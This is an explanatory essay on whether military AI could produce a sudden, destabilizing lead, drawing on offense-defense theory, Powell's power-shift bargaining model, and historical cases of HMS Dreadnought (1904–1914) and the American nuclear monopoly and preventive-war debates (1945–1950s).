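# Military AI and the Risk of a Sudden Lead: Offense, Defense and Deterrence

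## What offense, defense, offsets and first-strike windows mean

Military AI is software that takes over part of the work of seeing, planning or aiming in war. It sorts satellite images, suggests targets, steers drones and finds flaws in an enemy's computers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have used simpler versions for decades. The newer worry is that, because better software needs no new shipyard and copies cost little, one side's software could improve so fast that its rival is exposed before it can respond.

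Most of the ideas in this debate are older than AI and come from arguments over battleships, tanks and nuclear missiles. A *sudden lead* is a military advantage that appears faster than a rival can notice and respond to it. Such a lead may open a *window*, a limited period in which one side is much better placed to attack, or much more exposed to attack, than it will be later. An *offset* is a technical advantage that a state seeks in order to cancel a rival's strength in something else, as when an army with few tanks buys good anti-tank missiles. An offset that arrives slowly may open no window, because the rival has time to copy or counter it.

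During a window, governments most fear a *first strike*, an opening attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to hit back. The usual protection is a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

### The offense-defense balance

The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, splits it into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the rival's attack.

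*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. The paper treats the advantage of striking first separately, which seems right because a state can defend itself cheaply over ten years and still gain by striking first on a particular day.

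The money ratio matters most for arms races. Suppose 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of attack. A rival adds $1 billion of attacking forces, the state responds with $500 million of defense, the rival adds $250 million (if it responds at all), and the race dies out. If it instead takes two dollars of defense to cancel a dollar of attack, each response is bigger than the last.

Real prices are harder to interpret. Jervis recounted that after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts compared anti-tank missiles at $20,000 each with tanks at half a million dollars, or 25 missiles for the price of one tank, and concluded that defense had regained the advantage. Closer study of the war then cast doubt on that conclusion, and Jervis declined to say whether offense or defense had the advantage.

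One of the two main claims of offense-defense theory is that war is more likely when attack is easy. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, made the strongest version of this claim, that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. When attack is easy, even a state that only wants to keep what it has may find that attacking is the best way to keep it. Leaders also expect wars to be short and profitable. They react to ambiguous signs that a rival is arming, because if they waited for clear proof, the war would be over before their own factories delivered anything.

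The other claim is that the danger grows when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Jervis started from the *security dilemma*, the fact that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Where the weapons differ, the dilemma nearly disappears. A state that buys fixed forts and fixed guns threatens nobody much. Where they don't differ, a peaceful state and an aggressor buy the same things. Crossing the two claims gives four situations:

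| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | Suspicion remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but gives warning | Safest |

Jervis thought that most of history sits in the top right, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because of what leaders believed. Governments acted on the belief that whoever moved first could wreck the other side's mobilization. But they had badly misjudged the balance between offense and defense. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

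Before a state can attack, it has to build and deploy the weapons it needs. The warning in the bottom left box depends on Jervis's assumption that this almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise. Software weakens that assumption somewhat. A new version of a drone's targeting program may change what the drone can do without changing anything a satellite could photograph. A program's purpose is also not obvious from the program itself. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of pattern-recognition algorithms, which can detect intrusions into a network or help an intruder avoid detection.

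### What the critics say

Some critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive types or measure the balance between offense and defense. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its advancing troops. In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*, Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged the theory's usefulness, and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann replied. Glaser and Kaufmann generally argue that critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure.

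Keir Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2005) challenges the role that offense-defense theory gives to technology. It examines railways, nineteenth-century rifles and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and argues that technology rarely decides whether attack or defense wins and has even less influence on whether leaders choose war, which depends on their political aims. Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders act on what they believe the balance to be, so cases where they misread the technology, as in 1914, support the theory. Lieber also disputes that reading of 1914, arguing that German planners did not expect a short and easy war.

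Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that battles are decided by *force employment*, meaning how skillfully an army uses cover, spreads out, combines infantry with artillery and keeps reserves in depth. He compares two offensives whose results were the opposite of what we would expect if technology set the balance. In March 1918, German infantry broke through British lines in France with very few tanks, after years in which attacks with broadly similar weapons had failed. In July 1944, a British force with a large superiority in tanks and aircraft stalled near Caen against a deep German defense.

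The standard reply is to measure the balance on the assumption that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and to treat skill as a separate cause. This preserves the definition but makes it less realistic, since real armies often use their forces badly. Biddle kept the theory but proposed rebuilding it with force employment as the main variable.

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether shifts in the balance go with more wars and militarized disputes across the international system, and their results cast doubt on the theory. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that easy attack on land could even discourage war, because the outcome becomes more of a gamble and cautious leaders may hold back. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a newer model in which a moderate advantage for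 attack is the worst case, because states pay for large forces to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller.

Offense-defense theory is therefore weak as a general law of war and peace. It works better when applied to one pair of states and one form of attack, which is how it is most useful for analyzing AI.

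### Why AI does not push the balance one way

Even for one pair of states and one form of attack, the balance can change as both sides spend more. The 3-to-1 ratio above implicitly assumes that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this is often false. In their simplest example, a defender who can afford to wall off only half of a border gains little, because the attacker goes around the end. A defender with twice the money can close the border, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian frontier, is a historical example. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, so France would plausibly have fared better in the 1940 invasion if both it and Germany had had twice the resources.

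Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. When both sides invest little, increases in investment mostly help the attacker, who gets better at finding places the defender has not covered. Once the defender begins to cover everything, further increases help the defender. In an article for War on the Rocks, they applied the same reasoning to software flaws, where the defender eventually finds and fixes them all. They thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for missile defense but might hold for defense against drone swarms. It matters for AI because much of what AI does in war is increase the number of things that already exist, such as drones in the air, and whether more of them helps the attacker depends on how many there already are.

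Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows other scholars in comparing AI to electricity, because it goes into other technologies rather than being a single weapon. *Swords and Shields*, by the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn, examines how this affects the balance between offense and defense. Swarms of cheap drones may overwhelm air defenses and clear the way for manned aircraft, but autonomy also improves air defenses. Weapons that only guard a known piece of ground don't need to move, so they are probably cheaper and a defender can deploy more of them. A defender can also arrange the ground to confuse an attacker's machines, which can perform poorly even without such obstacles. The Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle that Russia tested in Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons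 were useless while it moved. However, a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

Corsi and colleagues lean slightly toward the view that AI favors offense, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than covering all of them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that there is no single answer.

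AI's effects on deterrence are mixed too. Lonergan notes that faster weapons make a threat to punish more believable, but they may also leave no time to call the punishment off, so an enemy who backs down can't be sure of escaping it. Better intelligence should reduce misjudgment. But a state that wants to deter with an AI capability has to show it somehow, and software is hard to show and tempting to keep secret.

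### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and the fear of surprise

A state makes a *preventive attack* because it expects the balance to get worse later, and a *preemptive attack* because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The difference is mostly one of time, since a government considering preventive war is looking years ahead, while one considering preemption may have hours. According to Jervis, Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but also said that no government which regarded war as inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

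Two sides that don't want a fight may still be pushed toward preemption because each fears the other will strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but the householder may shoot in case the burglar shoots. The burglar can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the householder can work that out as well. Each round of reasoning adds to the pressure to shoot.

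The spiral occurs only if shooting first helps. If both men were certain to survive the first shot and able to fire back, neither would have much reason to hurry. Strategists call the equivalent condition between states *crisis stability*, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It depends heavily on how vulnerable weapons are. Bombers parked in the open and unprotected missiles have to be launched before the enemy destroys them, while missiles in hardened silos can wait unless the attacker's warheads become accurate enough to destroy them. That possibility caused more than one scare during the Cold War.

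What decision makers believe matters as much as the weapons they have. Jervis remarked that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if decision makers had understood how vulnerable their forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### Why speed matters

War is destructive, so there is nearly always a division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a declining state may still attack because it cannot rely on the rising state's promises. The rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would gladly accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is stronger (Political Violence at a Glance, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*).

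A simplified version of Powell's model shows when this leads to war. Call the rising state R and the declining state D.

- In each period they share a benefit worth 1. R makes all the offers, and D accepts or fights.
- The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. A war costs D a lump sum c.
- R's chance of winning is p1 now, and p2 from the next period onward.
- A benefit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, where δ (the *discount factor*) is a little below 1.

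If D fights now, it expects (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c, which is its chance of winning times the value of the whole stream of benefits, less the cost of the war. If D waits, the most that R can give it this period is everything, or 1. After that R is stronger, and will offer only just enough to keep D from fighting, which is worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c to D. So D attacks when

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c]

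and this simplifies to

**δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²c**

If δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02. If R's chance of winning jumps from 0.40 to 0.50 in one period, the left-hand side is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, so D attacks. War now is worth 4 to D, while waiting is worth at most 3.7. To keep D from attacking, R would have to give D 1.3 this period, but only 1 is available.

Now suppose the same ten-point shift happens in five steps of 0.02. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.40 = −0.022 at the first step and 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.48 = −0.030 at the last, and it is negative at every step between, so peace holds. R gives D 0.58 of the benefit in the first period, then 0.56, and so on down to 0.50, and D's share drops to 0.30 only when the shift is over. D ends up as weak as the jump would have left it, but the loss it faces is never too big for R to compensate.

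In this model, a "period" is the time between one bargain and the next, and a lead is sudden when too much of it arrives before the two states can strike a new bargain.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. With c = 5, attacking is no longer worthwhile, which helps show why the prospect of nuclear retaliation matters so much. With δ = 0.99 and c still at 2, even the first small step is enough to cause war. Powell's explanation is that a very patient state considers a one-off loss trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of all future benefits, very patient states fight only over a shift larger than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of those benefits, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points.

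Preemption works by the same mechanism. A state that waits gives the enemy the chance to strike first, which worsens its own odds. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), drawing on Powell, describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. A state attacks because its odds are worsening quickly, and this can happen even where defense is generally easier than offense. The objections to offense-defense theory therefore weaken the argument about windows less than one might expect.

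In this simplified model, arming is free, each state acts as a single person, D can't copy R's improvement, and R can't choose to hold back. But the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war usually come from a decision to arm. A rival that can see that decision being made can often deter it by threatening to attack, so the danger comes mainly from arming the rival can't see.

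The model's biggest omission is uncertainty about whether the shift will happen. In the model, D knows p2 in advance. Suppose instead that neither state knows whether R's new system will work, so the odds jump to 0.50 with probability q and otherwise stay at 0.40. With δ = 0.9 and c = 2 as before, D attacks whenever q is above two-thirds. At q = 0.7, D goes to war even though there is a 30% chance that R would never have gained a lead. If only R knows whether the system works, D's position is harder still, because R would want to tell D that the system had failed whether or not it had.

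## HMS Dreadnought and the fear of a British surprise attack, 1904–1914

HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that the Royal Navy commissioned on 2 December 1906, is the best-known case before nuclear weapons of a single design suddenly devaluing existing forces. Similar ships soon became known as "dreadnoughts", and earlier battleships as "pre-dreadnoughts". Britain owned more pre-dreadnoughts than any other country, so it appeared to have the most to lose. Germany, which had been building up its fleet since 1898, needed almost three years to put an equivalent into service. In the same decade, German leaders feared that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbor without declaring war, and the admiral behind *Dreadnought* did suggest such an attack.

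### What was new about the ship

HMS *Duncan*, a battleship completed in 1903, carried four 12-inch guns and twelve 6-inch guns and could make 19 knots. *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, and its only other guns were light ones for fighting off torpedo boats. Its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots. A faster fleet can choose the range at which it fights, and at long range the heaviest guns do most of the damage.

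Hitting anything at that range depended on *fire control*, the instruments and methods for aiming at a moving ship several miles away. Gunners corrected their aim by watching for splashes, but when guns of several sizes fired together, they could not easily tell which splash came from which gun. A single size of heavy gun made this easier, but much of fire control was still unfinished in 1905. According to Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Admiral Sir John Fisher, who had become First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head) in October 1904, was counting on a calculator that the inventor Arthur Pollen was still developing.

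Portsmouth dockyard laid down HMS *Dreadnought* on 2 October 1905 and had the ship in service fourteen months later, partly by stockpiling material and taking gun mountings intended for two earlier battleships. The yard did not sustain that pace, and HMS *Neptune*, which it began in January 1909, took two years. Ross suggests that Fisher hurried *Dreadnought* partly to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programs.

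### Why Britain made its own fleet obsolete

The Admiralty had traditionally avoided radical designs, letting other navies innovate and relying on British shipyards to overtake them. By 1904 this approach looked riskier. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published plans for an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, had proposed one the same year. If somebody was going to build such a ship, Britain's older battleships would lose value whatever the Admiralty did. Britain could build warships faster and more cheaply than its rivals, so it had good reason to expect to win a race in which every navy started afresh.

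Cost was also a factor. Lord Selborne, the navy's political head, told the admirals to stop asking how to pay for the ideal plan and to ask how much fighting value they could get for each pound. Fisher scrapped large numbers of old ships, and using a single size of heavy gun simplified the supply of ammunition.

Fisher may not have wanted many more battleships. He preferred what was later called the *battlecruiser*, a ship with a battleship's guns but thinner armor and more speed. The 1905–06 program included one battleship, *Dreadnought*, and four battlecruisers, one of which the government later dropped. Ross sees *Dreadnought* as a demonstrator for turbines and uniform guns, and argues that it became popular at the expense of the battlecruisers Fisher preferred.

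The historian John Brooks argued in 2007 that Fisher had needlessly risked an arms race, and that a modest improvement on the older type would have kept Britain safe and delayed the escalation. Ross replies that slower ships with fewer big guns made no sense once Britain had ordered the battlecruisers. Germany's design work at the time also suggests that holding back would have delayed the escalation by less than Brooks supposes.

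### How long the lead lasted

German designers had been working on a larger battleship since 1903. In January 1905 they learned how heavily the British had armed their latest class, the *Lord Nelson*s, and heard estimates that the next class would be stronger. They started again, and on 18 March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a design with only one size of heavy gun. That was more than six months before Portsmouth Dockyard laid *Dreadnought*'s keel.

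Turning the design into ships took much longer. In May 1906 Germany allocated money for the first of them and for widening the Kiel Canal, the route between the Baltic and the North Sea, which was too small for the new battleships. In a 1907 letter printed in *Memories* (Fisher, 1919), Fisher told King Edward VII that Germany had begun no battleship or large cruiser in the 18 months to March and that *Dreadnought* had "paralysed" it. The word is too strong, because the designers kept working and funding had been approved. But Germany did not lay its first dreadnought keel until 1 June 1907, 20 months after *Dreadnought*'s. It began three more that summer. The first to enter service was *Nassau*, on 1 October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*.

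Dreadnought battleships in commission, leaving out battlecruisers:

| Date | Britain | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1907 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1908 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1909 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 1910 | 7 | 4 |
| End of 1911 | 10 | 7 |
| End of 1912 | 15 | 10 |
| End of 1913 | 18 | 13 |
| August 1914 | 20 | 13, with a 14th just entering service |

For more than two years, Britain's lead in the new battleships was one ship. Its second arrived in February 1909, about eight months before Germany's *Nassau*. Britain also had three battlecruisers by that spring, while Germany got its first in 1910. But in 1907 and 1908 the British advantage rested mostly on the old fleet that *Dreadnought* had supposedly made worthless. Fisher's letter cites a secret German document that put the British navy at four times the strength of the German one. By the end of 1913, Britain's lead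 in dreadnought battleships was less than one and a half to one. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, but that difference is too small to explain the drop.

Britain also feared a gap. In March 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, by the spring of 1912. Germany had nine by then, but Britain had meanwhile urgently ordered eight ships in a single year's program. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the minister who built the German fleet, later accused Fisher of engineering the scare to get a bigger budget, and Fisher called him a liar.

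### Tirpitz's danger zone

Tirpitz hoped to deter Britain without matching the Royal Navy ship for ship. A draft memo by the Imperial Naval Office, *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), starts from the premise that Germany could not attack Britain's maritime trade, because cruisers raiding it would need fortified bases overseas and Britain had far more of both. The alternative was a battle fleet at home that could damage the Royal Navy so badly that Britain, even if it won, would be vulnerable to other naval powers. A sensible British government would therefore leave Germany alone.

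Germany would be vulnerable while its fleet was growing to that size. Tirpitz called this period the *danger zone*, when the fleet would be big enough to give Britain a reason to destroy it but too small to inflict heavy losses if Britain attacked. According to the historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi, Tirpitz noted on 22 February 1905 that the next five years would be the most dangerous.

By that reckoning, the worst of the danger to Germany should have passed by 1910, but the danger zone had no fixed end because it depended on British as well as German shipbuilding. *Dreadnought* and its successors also led Germany to build battleships too large for the Kiel Canal, and it could not move them quickly between its two coasts until the wider canal opened. Fisher put the cost of the canal and dredging at £12.5 million, and noted with pleasure that deeper German harbors would let Britain's older battleships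 enter and fight there. According to the historian Michael Clemmesen, people expected Germany's vulnerability to end when the canal reopened in the summer of 1914. When the Kaiser and his commanders discussed war in December 1912, Tirpitz was still pleading for delay.

A British attack in these years would have been preventive. Britain is the declining state in Powell's model of power shifts, but its relative decline came a few ships at a time, and Parliament could fund more ships each year in response. Britain therefore never had to choose between fighting immediately and accepting a large loss of strength.

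### The war scare and Fisher's "Copenhagen"

In 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) examines the German belief that Britain might do the same to Germany.

The fear of a British surprise attack became acute before *Dreadnought* existed. In October 1904, while Russia was at war with Britain's ally Japan, a Russian fleet bound for the Far East fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea. Britain came close to war with Russia. At the same time, Fisher was concentrating British warships in home waters, and several British papers, some of them run by his acquaintances, published attacks on Germany. Arnold White wrote in the *Sunday Sun* that this was the best chance in 50 years to destroy the Russian and German navies. The *Army and Navy Gazette* recalled that Britain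 had wiped out a dangerous fleet before.

The German government took this seriously. Its ambassador in London reported White's article, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, demanded an explanation from the British ambassador. In December the Kaiser met the heads of the army and navy to discuss how to resist an attack. Their best idea was to seize Denmark when war broke out and block the straits into the Baltic. The Kaiser diverted troops for this over the objections of the army's chief of staff, Count Schlieffen. On Christmas Day Bülow wrote privately to a colleague that the Kaiser and the responsible military and naval authorities had all believed that Britain meant to attack suddenly. He had little reason to exaggerate in such a letter, so the fear was probably real.

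Fisher had in fact proposed something of the kind. According to the journalist J. A. Spender, Fisher told the King over dinner around the start of November 1904 that British ships could go to Kiel and march the German fleet off like a policeman with a drunk. The King replied, "My God, Fisher, you must be mad." Spender's account is the only one, and it came from Fisher. But Selborne also wrote to the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, that December about Fisher's plan for the fleet at Kiel. Selborne was appalled because he thought Fisher meant it.

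Fisher may not have been serious about a surprise attack on the German fleet. No surviving Admiralty paper contains even a brief study of one, and Fisher, who was famously secretive, told the story to a journalist he had only just met. More likely, he wanted it to reach Berlin. In April 1905, during a crisis between France and Germany over Morocco, he wrote to the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, that with French help Britain could have the German fleet, the Kiel Canal and Schleswig-Holstein within a fortnight. His main argument was that a German port in Morocco would be a grave danger to Britain, but he admitted to a Foreign Office official that this was "all rot". Lansdowne found the letter amusing and told Balfour that they could not go so fast.

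British leaders could not believe that anyone in Germany was afraid of Britain. In January 1905 the German ambassador in London wrote home that the British did not realize that Germany feared them. The next month Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would get its blow in before the other side had read in the papers that war had begun. The British press hardly noticed, but the Kaiser summoned the British ambassador in a rage. Balfour decided that the Germans were "ludicrously sensitive".

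If Fisher meant to deter Germany, he partly succeeded. Early in 1906 the Kaiser gave way over Morocco, saying that neither Germany's artillery nor its navy was fit for a war. But his fear of the British had also led him to seek an alliance with Russia that would close the Baltic to the British. The Tsar signed one in July 1905, but it collapsed when the Russian government backed out.

Fisher raised the idea with the King again in 1907 or early 1908 (his accounts differ), this time as a way to deal with a probable enemy before it grew too strong. Britain did not adopt the plan. In *Memories* (1919), Fisher regretted this and greatly overstated Britain's lead, claiming that in May 1907 it had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle and Germany none. Germany did have none, but Britain had only one. The other six were under construction or not yet begun, and Fisher's own letter of 1907 had counted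 ships "built and building".

### Revolution or one more step

Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, trace three generations of argument about what Fisher was trying to do. In Arthur Marder's account, which dominated from the 1960s, Fisher reformed a complacent navy to meet the German threat, and *Dreadnought* was central to that effort. If Marder was right, Britain deliberately opened a sudden lead over Germany. Tirpitz thought so too, claiming in *England and the German Fleet* (1920) that the Admiralty built the class on the assumption that Germany could not respond with ships of that size, though by then he was explaining Germany's defeat in the war.

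Jon Sumida, Nicholas Lambert and other revisionists agreed that there was a revolution but thought that *Dreadnought* hardly mattered to it. In their account, Fisher worried about money and about France and Russia. He wanted submarines and torpedo craft to guard the British coast while battlecruisers protected the empire. The lead he wanted was in long-range gunnery, and Britain had not achieved it by 1906. Germany was alarmed by a different lead, which was largely a by-product.

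Seligmann and Morgan-Owen side with a third group, who think the navy adapted step by step. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann criticizes revisionists for dismissing inconvenient documents as smokescreens and assuming that the documents they need were destroyed. About 98 percent of the Admiralty's registered files are gone, so a missing file proves very little, but the surviving indexes would usually show whether it had existed. Fisher also stationed the newest battleships in a fleet facing the North Sea, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had given up on battleships.

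If change was gradual, Britain's lead in ideas was short or nonexistent, and the German design of March 1905 supports this. Britain's lead in usable ships was longer. Germany settled on uniform big guns before *Dreadnought*'s keel was laid, but it still lacked the money, the docks and a wide enough canal, and needed four and a half years to get *Nassau* to sea.

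## The American nuclear monopoly and the case for preventive war, 1945–1961

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. For four years no other country had one. Britain's lead over Germany before 1914 had been one of numbers and timing, but the United States had a weapon that its main rival, the Soviet Union, lacked altogether. American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Some of them, along with some well-known outsiders, wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, either to destroy Soviet power or to dictate terms. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both refused.

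Soviet spies had reported on the American project during the war, so the bomb did not surprise the Soviet government. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible.

### What the monopoly amounted to

In the table below, the American figures come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and the Soviet figures from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP put online.

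| Year | American warheads | Of these, deliverable by bomber | Soviet warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 640 | 549 | 25 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 800 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 2,200 | 200 |

Other counts are lower. One estimates that the United States had nearly 300 bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets.

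In the first years, the United States could have done less at short notice than even these small numbers suggest. The bombs of 1948 weighed about five tons each, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers had been modified to carry them. The Air Force also planned to fight from overseas bases, as it had in the Second World War. Henry Rowen, a defense analyst who later worked at the Pentagon, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that moving the aircraft and their equipment to places such as Britain, North Africa and Greenland would have taken weeks. Soviet commanders could have used those weeks to advance into Western Europe.

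In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee to assess what an atomic air offensive would achieve. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It expected the attacks to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

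### The Soviet test comes early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American scientific and military experts had expected it no earlier than 1952 and probably later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. In a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA still called mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. By then an American weather plane had collected radioactive dust from the test over the North Pacific. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident. Truman accepted the evidence and announced the test on 23 September.

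Anyone planning to attack just before the monopoly's expected end would therefore have picked a date several years too late. The United States, unlike the declining state in Powell's model, did not know when its odds would get worse.

The United States kept its nuclear advantage after the Soviet test ended its monopoly. In mid-1950 the Soviet Union could strike the United States only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships. American planners expected the Soviets to be capable of a heavy surprise attack within four or five years. This gave advocates of preventive war a second deadline, around 1954.

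### Who wanted to attack first

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. He thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, so the idea was not urgent.

Others wanted an ultimatum. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leading the British opposition, told the American ambassador in London that it was time to order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and to raze Soviet cities if they refused.

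After the Korean War began in June 1950, American officials started to call for preventive war in public. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in an August speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The following week General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

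Matthews and Anderson were less unusual than these reprimands suggest. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that preventive-war thinking was widespread in the early nuclear age, above all in the Air Force. The title refers to the belief that the American nuclear lead was losing value every year. He also argues that this belief influenced decisions well short of preventive war. In 1950 and 1951 American leaders avoided widening the Korean War partly because they thought the country was unready for a general war, and they became bolder as rearmament took effect.

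### Why NSC 68 rejected preventive war

*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy from April 1950, contains the fullest official discussion of preventive war. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The review sets out the case for war before rejecting it. Supporters of war held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way that suited it. Some added that democracies would probably mobilize their resources against Soviet expansion only under the pressure of a war. Nitze's team considered this a powerful argument.

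Their main objection was military. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet leaders surrender, and the surviving Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow and wreck the countries the United States was trying to protect. They also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home. Many people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterward.

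NSC 68 rejected preventive war but allowed preemption, meaning a strike when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin. It also noted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements, which ruled out an ultimatum.

NSC 68 recommended a rapid military build-up to push the dangerous date further into the future. Powell's declining state can only bargain or fight, but the United States could also arm. Between 1950 and 1954 the Soviet stockpile grew from 5 warheads to 150, but the number of warheads American bombers could deliver grew from 369 to 1,500.

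### Eisenhower and the first offset

In September 1953, eight months after becoming president, Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of sustaining a military build-up indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He added that Americans might then have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Eisenhower was thinking through a problem and did not propose an attack.

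Relying on nuclear weapons was cheaper than raising enough troops to counter the Soviet army. American planners estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 army divisions. In 1952 the NATO allies set a target of 96, which they could not afford. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved *NSC 162/2*, a policy paper directing the United States to treat nuclear weapons as no less available in a war than other munitions. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers to about 1 million by 1957. *America's Cold Warrior* notes that Eisenhower's administration built thousands of nuclear weapons while cutting military spending and balancing the budget. Pentagon officials later called this policy the first offset.

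*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) dates the strategy of *massive retaliation* to 1954–60. The United States threatened to answer even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The threat was easy to make but became less believable each year as the Soviet Union gained the means to retaliate. The conventional weakness it was meant to offset was also exaggerated, since American analysts concluded in the 1960s that many of the Soviet Union's 175 divisions were badly under strength.

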